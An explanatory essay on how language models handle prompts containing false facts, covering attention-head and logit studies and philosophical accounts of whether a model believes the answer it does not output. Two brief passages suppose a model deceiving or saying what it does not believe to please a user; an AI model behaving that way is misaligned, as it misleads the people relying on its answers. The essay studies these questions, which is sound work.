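# When a language model recalls one answer and gives another, does it believe the answer that lost?

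## What happens inside a model when two answers compete?

A language model predicts how a piece of text will continue. Given a question, it computes a score for every possible next word, and its reply depends on those scores. Different parts of the network can raise the scores of different words during the same computation. The clearest cases come from prompts that contain a false claim about something the model learned in training. Some parts of the network raise the score of the true answer and others raise the score of the false one, but the model gives only one answer. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict or a competition of mechanisms, and they have mostly studied which answer wins and how to change the result. The losing answer is the interesting one for a philosopher of mind because the model may believe it.

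Two answers compete when a model gets the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model can recall Warsaw, which its training text pairs with Poland many times, or copy London from the prompt.

### Scores as sums

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with a set of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. At the last token of the prompt, one head might put most of its weight on "London" and copy information from that token to the last position. A feed-forward layer then transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers have traced much of a model's stored factual knowledge to these feed-forward layers. A forward pass is one run of the whole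 network, from the input text to a score for every possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that makes the competition easy to follow. Every head and every feed-forward layer reads from a running total and adds its own output to it. By the last layer the total is simply the sum of the starting numbers and everything the components have added. To get the score of a particular token, its logit, the model multiplies this total by a fixed set of weights belonging to that token. Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so the logit splits into one contribution per component:

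logit of London = contribution of head 1 + contribution of head 2 + … + contribution of the last feed-forward layer

Real models rescale the total before the final step, though Elhage and colleagues leave this out of their main account. Within a single forward pass, the rescaling applies equally to all the contributions, so it changes their size but not which answer each component favours.

The model then turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. Only the gaps between logits affect how likely one answer is relative to another. An answer that leads by one point is about 2.72 times as likely as its rival, and one that leads by three is about 20 times as likely.

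A pathway is a set of components that together push the output towards one answer. As an invented example, suppose that for the Polish prompt the recall pathway adds 6 to Warsaw's score, the copying pathway adds 9 to London's, and another head subtracts 2 from London's.

| Component | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Recall pathway | +6 | 0 |
| Copying pathway | 0 | +9 |
| Suppressing head | 0 | −2 |
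| Logit | 6 | 7 |

London scores 7 and Warsaw scores 6. If every other token scores much lower, London's probability is about 73% and Warsaw's is about 27%. Without the suppressing head, London would score 9 and Warsaw would still score 6, making the probabilities about 95% and 5%.

Warsaw is the losing answer here, meaning an answer that some pathway supports in a forward pass but that the model does not output. In these numbers, nothing lowered Warsaw's score, so it would be a mistake to say that the model "suppressed" it. Warsaw's total was smaller than London's, even though London was the inhibited answer, meaning the one that some component pushed down.

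The same output could also arise if copying added 7 to London's score, recall added 9 to Warsaw's, and some head subtracted 3 from Warsaw's. The scores would again be 7 and 6, and the probabilities 73% and 27%, but this time the losing answer would be inhibited as well as outscored. The model's reply and its full list of output probabilities would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the contributions inside the network.

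In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analyze a suppressing head of this sort in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head detects that prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary text.

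Their work also shows why the 95% figure above should be interpreted carefully. The head responds to what earlier components have predicted, so if an experimenter removes the copying, the head has nothing to suppress and the subtraction disappears too. The sum describes one forward pass exactly, but it is a much weaker guide to what the model would do if a component were removed.

### A competition with no false prompt

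Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Washington state, and it answers Seattle, with Olympia a close second. If the logits are 8 for Seattle and 7.5 for Olympia, the probabilities are about 62% and 38%. The prompt contains no false statement for the model to copy. Seattle presumably scores well because it is the state's biggest city and appears with "Washington" in text about almost every topic except state government.

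This case is cleaner than the Polish one because the prompt doesn't suggest a context in which Seattle would be the right output. When a prompt opens with "The capital of Poland is London", the user might be setting up a story or a puzzle, and London would then be the right output.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied questions of this type in 18 language models ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They used 42 countries and US states whose most populous city is not the capital, such as Illinois, where Chicago competes with Springfield. To see which city was ahead at each layer, they used the logit lens, which takes the network's running total at that layer and applies the final scoring step immediately, skipping the remaining layers.

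In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the big city led in the middle layers and the capital overtook it later. The big city led throughout in GPT-2, the smallest model, while the capital led throughout in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest. On 20 comparison items where the wrong city was not a strong competitor, such as Marseilles against Paris, the capital led at every depth in all three models.

Hu and colleagues measure this reversal and call it "change of mind". They compute the log-odds of the capital over the big city at each layer and take the lowest value, m. If m is zero or higher, the big city never led and the measure is 0. Otherwise, the measure is the final log-odds, capped at zero, minus m. If the log-odds rise from −3 in the middle to +1 at the end, the measure is 3. If they rise from −3 to only −1, it is 2, even though the model still outputs the wrong city, because the capital has made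 up most of the difference. An answer can therefore gain on its rival through half the network and still lose, which is roughly what happens with Olympia.

The name overstates what was measured, because a difference in log-odds that changes sign between layers does not establish that a mind held the earlier view. The logit lens is also imperfect, since the middle layers were not trained to produce a final answer. But Hu and colleagues checked some of their models with a refined version and got similar results.

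### The founding experiments

The Polish example comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They paired each of 248 countries and territories with every capital except its own to make 62,992 prompts, each a false statement followed by the question. They ran these through the GPT-2 models and Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, and tallied which city appeared in each reply.

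The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model answered with the real capital. Models were less likely to answer with the false city when that city was also very common there, as Beijing is. Larger models gave the memorised capital more often than smaller ones, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size Yu and colleagues tested.

They then split the logits of Warsaw and London into each head's contribution, as in the sum above, and looked for heads that consistently raised one city's logit relative to the other's. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, one head in layer 15 stood out for raising the memorised city's logit. The untouched model gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the memorised city 43% of the time. After Yu and colleagues multiplied that head's contribution by −0.7, the figures were 86.2% and 4%. Because the multiplier is negative,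 the intervention reversed the head's contribution instead of just removing it, so a head that had been adding to Warsaw's logit now subtracted from it.

Pushing the model towards memorised answers was harder. Strengthening the same head raised their share only from 43% to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) later found a similar asymmetry by adding a steering vector to the internal state of three small models. Switching a model from recall to copying was easy, but the reverse worked only at one position in the prompt. Yu and colleagues also found that their head's effect did not carry over to questions outside geography. The head seems to promote place names, so it is unlikely to be a general truth-telling component.

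*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts and a blunter prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The team ran 10,000 such prompts through GPT-2 small and repeated the test on the much larger Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small copied the answer given in the prompt, such as "Google", 96% of the time.

Ortu and colleagues' findings about the other 4% are the most useful result in this literature for the question of the losing answer. Two attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the copied word. Both attended mainly to "Google", the false word in the prompt, and lowered its score, while doing little to raise the score of "Apple". One of them is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had already analysed. When Ortu and colleagues switched off both heads, factual answers fell from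 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia raised the rate from 30% to 50%.

So when the fact won in these models, it was often because something had suppressed its rival. In the invented sum, this happens if the suppressing head takes 4 from London instead of 2. Warsaw then wins by 6 to 5 without any extra support.

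### What the replications changed

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated these experiments in 2025. Both reproduced the main results on the original models but found reasons to interpret the results more cautiously.

Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model gets right when no false statement precedes them. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) checked this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts met that condition for GPT-2 small, compared with 9,137 for Pythia. In nearly half of the GPT-2 cases, then, the model would not have ranked the correct answer first even without the false statement. Such an answer is a weak candidate for something the model believed and then failed to output. The pattern of competing heads survived when Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again, which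 suggests that the mechanism is real even if the original sample was a poor one for studying lost knowledge.

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the finding that a few heads decide the answer mostly did not hold. Only one head strongly promoted the copied word. Disabling it, or boosting the two heads that most promoted the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not determine whether the work is spread over many components in this model or the logit lens fails to find the ones that matter.

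Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, as in the Polish example, also raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small gave the fact from 5% to about half. Much of the copying in the original experiment seems to have come from the model completing a sentence it had just seen. Boosting the two heads as well nearly eliminated the false answers, but more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts then got a reply that was neither the fact nor the falsehood. One would expect this if the heads only lower the score of the false answer. Lowering London's score helps every other word in the vocabulary, so Warsaw becomes the answer only if it was already close behind.

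Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the idea of a "factual" head by making the first sentence of the prompt true, so that the model had only to repeat the stated answer. If the heads picked out falsehoods, strengthening them should have done no harm. But when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer by ten, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B each gave the correct word less than 70% of the time. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, whether it is true or false. They raised the rate of factual answers in the earlier experiments because the word about to be copied there was always false.

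Campregher and colleagues also noticed that in 62% of the prompts in the GPT-2 data, the subject already contains the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the heads strengthened, the model gave the fact on 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. So in many of the cases where memory seemed to win against copying, the model may have copied the answer from the subject. A losing answer can count as recalled only if it comes from somewhere other than the prompt.

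The labels "recall" and "copying" are also less stable than in the invented sum. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads of the small model Gemma-2b by how strongly they favoured the prompt's answer when a single false sentence came first. When they replaced the sentence with a paragraph of coherent false evidence, two of the top four heads favoured the remembered answer instead. The heads also interfere with one another. With the paragraph in place, the probability of the true capital was 0.03. Silencing the one head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and silencing the top three raised it to 0.24, but silencing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A pathway is therefore specific to a prompt and a model, and the same head may favour the other answer on the next prompt.

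The two answers still compete. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in prompts of 31 lines and found that models with attention heads repeated them on 93.5% to 100% of items, even where the model answered correctly without the planted text. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) studied models that learn to work out an answer from examples in the prompt, and found that the heads favouring a straight copy keep affecting the result after the correct answer takes over the output.

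Most of this evidence comes from small models without the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and Dotsinski and colleagues warn against extending it to assistants. But it is good evidence that a single forward pass can contain real support for an answer the model doesn't give, either because another answer has more support or because some component of the model reduces the support for the first.

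### Three readings of the losing answer

When the model outputs Seattle with Olympia half a point behind, or London with Warsaw one point behind, the logits alone are generally not enough to show that it believes the answer that lost. A logit measures how strongly the network favours a word as the next one, and a state generally has to do more than favour a word to count as a belief. Researchers can also examine the model's internal state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) test whether that state ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's output does.

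On the belief reading, the model believes the losing answer but does not output it. On the candidate reading, the losing answer is only a possible response that the network computed and the model never believed. On the in-between reading, it is not quite right either to say that the model believes the losing answer or to deny it.

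## What would make the losing answer a belief?

Whether the model believes that Warsaw is the capital depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some look for a state inside the believer, while others look at what the believer says, does and concludes, and give little weight to the mechanism behind it. The answer also depends on whether "the model believes that Warsaw is the capital" describes something lasting about the model or something that happened during one forward pass, which are easy to confuse.

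### What the model knows and what happened in the pass

Suppose a geography teacher has spent the morning planning a school trip to London. When a pupil asks her for the capital of Poland, she says "London", then corrects herself. She still believes that the capital is Warsaw when she says "London", just as she did while asleep the night before. This is a standing belief, one that a person holds even when not using it. An occurrent belief is active at the moment, as when she looks at a map of Poland and thinks of Warsaw as its capital.

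We can't tell from the slip whether she also had an occurrent belief about Warsaw. Perhaps "Warsaw" came to mind and lost to the word she had been saying all morning, or perhaps it didn't come to mind until she heard her mistake. Her standing belief is the same either way, so the fact that she knew the answer all along is no evidence that a thought about Warsaw was present and lost.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model's standing representations would be in its weights, the numbers that training fixes and that every conversation shares. Its occurrent representations would be activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes in response to a particular prompt. The losing answer in a forward pass is an activation, so whether it is an occurrent belief is a separate question from whether the model has the standing belief that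 Warsaw is the capital.

Asking the model about Poland in many other ways, without the false sentence, tests whether it has the standing belief. GPT-2 small often failed the simplest version of this test in Dotsinski and colleagues' replication, so it probably had no standing belief in those cases. Testing for the occurrent belief requires looking inside the forward pass.

One argument suggests that the standing belief is harder to ascribe than the occurrent one. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong counterevidence. After training, a model's weights stay the same whatever a user types. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a model might then have occurrent beliefs, which change as the prompt supplies evidence, while the representations in its weights guide its answers without being beliefs. But it seems odd to assess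 the weights on their own, since the belief would presumably belong to the whole system that gives the answers. If a user tells a model that a country moved its capital last week, that system's later answers in the conversation can change.

### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that someone believes a claim when they have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role in their thinking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: the states can be true or false, they have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want a beer and believe there is one in the fridge tend to go to the fridge.

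It is hard to show that the Warsaw activation meets the first of these conditions. The sum of logits shows only that a component raises the score of the word "Warsaw", which can't be true or false the way the sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" can.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes three conditions for an activation to represent something. First, it must carry information about some feature, which researchers test by training a probe, a simple separate program that tries to read the feature off the activation. Second, the network must use that information, so that changing the activation changes the output in a way that makes sense. Third, the activation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires at flies and occasionally at bees. We need a reason to say that it represents flies and makes mistakes about bees, rather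 than that it represents "fly or bee" and never makes a mistake. The usual reason is that evolution kept the cell because it helped the frog catch flies.

A language model's history is its training. If training shaped the Warsaw activation only to predict which word follows "the capital of Poland is", the activation's function may be to track text rather than Poland. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training can change this, because human raters prefer factually accurate answers and so select for states that track facts. The founding experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia, which never had that training. If the argument is right, the losing answers in those experiments are worse candidates for belief than a losing answer in a modern chat assistant.

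Losing does not by itself stop the recalled answer from being a belief. In the invented sum, removing the recall pathway's 6 points and leaving everything else unchanged would raise London's probability from about 73% to over 99%, so the losing activation does affect the output. Representationalists don't require a belief to win every time, but they do require it to behave like a belief in other ways. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against dispositionalism*, say that a state is a belief because of the regularities in how the mind acquires, stores and changes it. On their account, the output of one pass matters much less than whether the Warsaw state came from evidence and would change with evidence.

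In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists need to explain which representation causes a given behavior. He calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. It is a fair worry about the Polish prompt, where the London and Warsaw contributions both affected the probabilities and it isn't obvious which of them determines the reply.

### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

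Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the representationalist idea into conditions that researchers can check. They propose to look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model tags a claim as true or false (or gives it a level of confidence) and uses the tag in deciding what to output. The more such a representation meets their conditions, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on it. An economist can learn which weather a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and seeing which bet they take, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain.

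*Accuracy.* The tags should be right reasonably often on claims where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is a rate over many claims, so it can't be a property of a single activation, even a correct one. A high rate can still mislead if the test sentences are too narrow. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the test sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

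*Coherence.* A model that tags "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true should tag "Warsaw is not the capital of Poland" as false, and rewording the claim shouldn't change the tag. The tags should also work for combined claims, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland and Proust was a French author". A single activation can't be coherent or incoherent on its own. The output probabilities, 73% for London and 27% for Warsaw, add up to 100%, as a rational person's degrees of belief should, but only because the last step of the computation makes any set of scores do so. They are also probabilities of words, and Millière and Buckner cite Keeling and Street's argument that there is no good way to get from the probability of a word to a degree of belief in a claim. For example, a model might give "Warsaw" a low probability as the next word only because it was likely to begin its reply with "The".

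*Uniformity.* The same method of reading the tags should work for cities, numbers, plants and every other subject. Otherwise we couldn't use a probe trained on facts we already know to learn the model's view of new ones. Here too a single activation can't qualify. The recall heads in the earlier experiments don't look promising either, since their effects depended on the subject and the prompt. There is also some evidence against uniformity in truth tags. Marks and Tegmark found that truth seemed to be marked differently in positively and negatively worded sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this condition as partly practical, so a complicated set of tags could still pass if researchers learned where to look for each kind of claim.

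*Use.* The model should tend to use the tags to determine its output, in the way it would use beliefs. Researchers can test this by changing a tag and seeing whether the model gets worse at things that depend on it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and it picks the umbrella. If researchers push its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the tag as a belief.

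A single losing activation could meet only the use condition, and only weakly. Herrmann and Levinstein define use in terms of the probabilities the model outputs, not its top word, so the 6 points for Warsaw count as some use even though London wins. But the umbrella state does much more than raise the score of one word in one pass.

Accuracy, coherence and uniformity are properties of a way of reading the model across many sentences. So for the Polish prompt, we need to find out whether the network has a truth tag that meets these conditions, and whether that tag marks "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true while the model outputs London. If so, the belief reading is well supported. Neither the score of the word "Warsaw" nor the output can settle this. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, so what a model outputs depends on more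 than what it believes. They don't claim that any existing model meets all four conditions, and if none did, they would stop describing models as having beliefs.

### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists think that believing something consists in being disposed to act and react in certain ways. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, look in the fridge when they want a beer, be surprised if there is none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. Believing it means matching this pattern well enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

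Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* calls a broader version of this idea "superficialism". On this view, the facts that make someone a believer are all near the surface, and brain states and low-level architecture don't count. If an object made of solid balsa wood somehow always behaved exactly like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, a superficialist who cared only about behaviour would say that it believed this too. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience. Since it is unclear whether AI systems have any, he suggests the term "belief*" for a system that has the right behaviour and inferences, whether or not it has conscious experience.

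A language model has the belief* that Warsaw is the capital if it consistently says so when asked, often says so when the fact is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and tends to draw the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions should also be fairly stable unless someone presents evidence against the claim. Schwitzgebel thinks that language models do well on widely known facts like the capital of France and badly on many others, so one has to check fact by fact. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then reached the correct answer, cobalt, by the end of the same reply. Later models may well do better on that question.

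On this account, a large model that passes these checks has the standing belief* about Warsaw. A superficialist wouldn't say that the losing activation is a belief or that it isn't, because an activation is the wrong kind of thing to be one. In the earlier invented sums, one network suppressed Warsaw and another didn't, but both gave the same probabilities. Those two networks would differ in what they believe only if the suppression made their answers to other prompts differ.

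Schwitzgebel allows that people sometimes fail to act on a belief. Joe may know there is beer in his fridge and not offer any because he is stingy, or because a gunman has told him not to. These failures have an excuse and are limited to a narrow range of circumstances. Once the gunman leaves, Joe goes back to behaving like someone who knows he has beer. But if Joe understands the question, is under no threat and sincerely denies having beer, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't know it's there. Schwitzgebel is less sure about distraction, which he thinks can leave it vague what someone believes.

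A dispositionalist can excuse the teacher's slip because she corrects herself and gets Warsaw right for the rest of her life. The Polish prompt is similar, at least for a model that says Warsaw once the false sentence is removed. The Seattle case is weaker evidence of belief, because the model failed the most basic test, a plain question, even though nothing in the prompt suggested the wrong answer. The model could still turn out to believe that Olympia is the capital if it used Olympia elsewhere, for example when someone asked where the state legislature meets. Otherwise, losing by only half a logit doesn't make Olympia a belief.

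Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out identifying belief by internal structure. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he imagined scientists finding the exact structure that people have when they believe that their daughter is at school, and wrote, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism." Researchers can examine the structure of language models much more easily than that of brains. But the attention heads they have found can switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other when a sentence is expanded into a paragraph, which is far from the kind of structure he imagined.

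### Interpretationism

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system if treating it as a rational agent explains its behaviour. Daniel Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by assuming it has beliefs and desires really is a believer. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

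An interpretationist should explain the reply "London" by saying that the model believes Warsaw is the capital and wants to go along with what the user has said. On this account, the model keeps its standing belief about Warsaw even when it answers "London." The account also explains why a good model will say "Warsaw" when the false sentence is removed. If the model instead believed that London is the capital and wanted to tell the truth, it would say "London" in both cases.

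We can defend almost any claim about what a model believes by attributing the right desire to it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this possibility when they discuss how much a model's answers change with small changes in wording. They think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. The instability may be real, or the model may have steady beliefs and a steady goal of pleasing the user, which leads it to say things it doesn't believe. To choose between these explanations, we need a case where they predict different behaviour. For example, a model that wants to please should switch to Warsaw if the user says they need the correct answer for an exam.

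Interpretationists have no more reason than superficialists to care about a particular activation, but they can still take the losing answer into account because it can appear in behaviour. Many systems pick the next word at random in proportion to its probability, so a model that gives Warsaw 27% would say it about one time in four. An observer could discover this from a hundred replies, without looking inside the model.

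Ordinary people ascribe beliefs without any of this theory, and some philosophers think they are entitled to. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends everyday practice as a reasonable starting point for ascribing undemanding states like belief to language models, though further evidence can overturn it. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that our talk of models answering questions makes sense only if the models have beliefs and intentions behind their answers. Someone who saw only the reply "London" would probably say that the model thinks London is the capital. If they also saw it answer the same question correctly without the false sentence, they would more likely say that the user had misled it or that it was playing along.

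### Entertaining and accepting

A person can represent a claim without believing it. To judge that "London is the capital of Poland" is false, one has to understand it, and for that moment one is entertaining it. Language models have to represent the false sentence too, if only to process the prompt. So an internal state with the right content isn't enough for belief, and this is the best argument for the candidate reading of Warsaw. The network may bring up Warsaw in the way that someone doing a crossword tries a word to see whether it fits. (Some people use "belief" more loosely. The psychologist Steven Sloman's sense covers an answer that one is merely drawn to.)

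The Warsaw state would be more than a candidate word mainly if, unlike a crossword guess, it affected other conclusions, such as what the model concludes about the Polish parliament or the river that runs through the capital.

Acceptance is close to belief, but a person can accept a claim without believing it. To accept a claim is to treat it as a basis for action in some context. A lawyer may accept, for the length of a trial, that her client is innocent. To simplify a calculation, an engineer may accept that a surface has no friction. Someone who reads "The capital of Poland is London" at the start of a puzzle might accept it and answer "London" while still believing that the capital is Warsaw. The losing answer, "Warsaw", would then be the one they believe.

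But accepting a claim also takes more than repeating a word. A model that had accepted that London is the capital of Poland would say, if asked, that the Thames runs through the Polish capital. We would have no particular reason to expect that answer from a model that had only copied "London". GPT-2 small seems more likely to have been copying, because it repeated the false word much less often once a question replaced the half-finished sentence.

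The false sentence might also change what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models learn from their prompts and may update their beliefs for the length of a conversation. If so, Warsaw is what the model believed before the conversation started, rather than a belief that lost in this pass. They suggest that some beliefs should perhaps be stable enough to survive new information. Ideally, a single unsupported sentence wouldn't overturn a fact that the model has seen thousands of times.

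### Whose belief would it be?

So far "the model" has stood for several things that might not have the same beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation mainly concern the network, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that companies build from it. They also consider the idea that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which would explain why a model seems to change its views from one conversation to the next.

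If the believer is the network, its answer to the Polish prompt resembles a slip, because it outputs London once and Warsaw almost everywhere else. If the believer is the agent in one conversation, the false sentence has been there for its whole existence, so deleting the sentence and asking again would test a different agent. One would have to continue the same conversation and ask, for example, whether the statement about London was correct.

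The believer might also be a persona, a character the network produces. In a novel about a Poland governed from London, the narrator believes that London is the capital, and the network can produce that narrator while storing the fact that Warsaw is the real capital. A chatbot's helpful assistant may be a persona too. So the answer "London" could accurately report what a persona believes even though the network has stored "Warsaw."

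What a system believes and what its network recalls can differ even more clearly in what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call language agents. A language agent combines a network with a program that keeps a file of observations, plans and goals in ordinary English and feeds the relevant ones back to the network when it has to decide what to do. They say that the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in the file. Suppose the file contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is London", and the agent books a flight to London to visit the Polish parliament. The network may still raise the score of Warsaw each time it processes that sentence. On their account, the agent believes that London is the capital, and Warsaw is information in one of its parts. It would be hard to say that the agent believes both without accepting fragmentation, the view that one mind can hold several separate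 bodies of belief.

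## Does the losing answer do any of the work of a belief?

Researchers have tested whether the losing answer does some of the things a belief about Warsaw would have to do. Their results are easy to overinterpret, because "the model still had the right answer inside" can mean three things. The answer is decodable if a researcher with the right tool can read it off the model's internal state. It is causally effective if changing that state changes the output. It is believed only if the state also does the other things a belief does, such as staying the same when someone rewords the question and changing when someone provides good evidence.

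A state can be decodable without affecting the model's output. For example, a tool might detect from the activation for "Warsaw" that the word has six letters, even if no later layer uses that information. A state that does affect the output still need not be a belief. In the Polish example, the copying pathway determines the reply, but it may only be repeating a word.

### Reading two answers out of the model's reasoning

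The experiment closest to the Polish example comes from Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They falsely told models, for example, that the capital of France is New York, and then asked, "What is the capital of France?" Each model reasoned in its own words before giving a final answer. The researchers call the representations of Paris and New York competing beliefs and the final answer an action.

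Their broad definition of belief covers any representation of a concept that emerges inside the model in response to the input, so Paris and New York both count as beliefs as soon as both appear. Someone who favours the candidate reading could call the same representations candidates without changing any of the data. The measurements are still useful because they show how much of the losing answer remains in the model while the other one wins.

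The measure is called belief dominance. The researchers save the model's internal state at one layer and one token of its reasoning. They then start a second run of the same model on the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing its state for "x" with the saved one. The model carries on writing, and what it writes tends to describe whatever the saved state represented. The researchers try the swap at every tenth layer of the second run. The saved state scores 1 for Paris if the word "Paris" appears in any of these attempts, and 0 otherwise.

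Averaging the scores over all the saved states gives the belief dominance of Paris. Suppose there are 100 saved states, from 20 layers and 5 tokens. If 12 produce "Paris" and 47 produce "New York", the dominances are 0.12 and 0.47. The researchers subtract the false answer's dominance from the true one's, giving −0.35 here. In practice, they used only a band of middle and upper layers where the signal was clearest, and only the tokens at which they could read at least one of the two answers.

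They tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B (the numbers give billions of parameters) on 300 factual questions each. Every question was one that the model got right when nothing contradicted it, so the true answer was available to compete. These are the median differences, with positive numbers favouring the true answer:

| What the prompt contains besides the question | Llama | Gemma |
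|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| A passing mention of the false answer | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| The false answer, credited to an encyclopedia | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| The false answer, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| The false answer, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | 0.12 | −0.49 |

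Mentioning the false answer in passing, such as "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, made a small difference. Stating it as fact made a much bigger one. Llama still leaned towards the true answer with every kind of prompt, while Gemma usually switched to the false one. In Llama, the difference in dominance had a correlation of 0.73 with the true answer's logit just before the model replied, and −0.71 with the false answer's. In Gemma, these correlations were weaker, at 0.44 and −0.36.

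When the models gave the true answer, the false one was often still easy to read from their internal states. This isn't surprising, since a model that explains why it rejects New York has to write about New York. But when they gave the false answer, as when the model says London instead of Warsaw, there was usually almost nothing left of the true one. The models had a standing grasp of the fact, but if the true answer was also an occurrent belief while they reasoned, it left very little trace.

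Llama was a partial exception when the prompt told it to treat the user's input as absolutely authoritative. It gave the false answer but kept a stronger representation of the true one. One would expect this if the model were following the instruction without changing its belief, though the stronger representation could also mean only that the true answer was a stronger candidate for output.

The experiment doesn't show what happened in any single forward pass. Each token of the reasoning takes its own pass, and the reasoning on factual questions averaged about 100 tokens in Llama and 70 in Gemma. Suppose Paris appeared at 19 of 20 layers at one token and at no other token, while New York appeared at the 19 other tokens. Paris would have been a serious rival in that pass, but its dominance over all 20 tokens would be about 5%.

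The model's own writing is another complication, because once the model has written that an encyclopedia is a reliable source, those words become part of the input to every later pass. Some of what the researchers decode may therefore be information about text the model has already written. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave comparing the internal states with the written reasoning to future work.

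### What happens when researchers strengthen the losing answer

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also intervened to test whether dominance affects the final answer. They looked in the first half of the reasoning for a token where they could read the losing answer but couldn't read the winning one at any layer. They doubled the internal state from that token and added it to the model's state at every tenth token until just before the final answer, rescaling the sum each time so that the state's size didn't change. Then they compared the gap between the two answers' logits with and without the intervention.

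On the factual questions, strengthening the false answer succeeded in 85.4% of cases in Gemma and 75.5% in Llama. Strengthening the true answer succeeded in 66.7% of cases in Gemma and 83.3% in Llama. The same test had success rates of 67.3% to 82.6% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", where the model has to say what "it" refers to.

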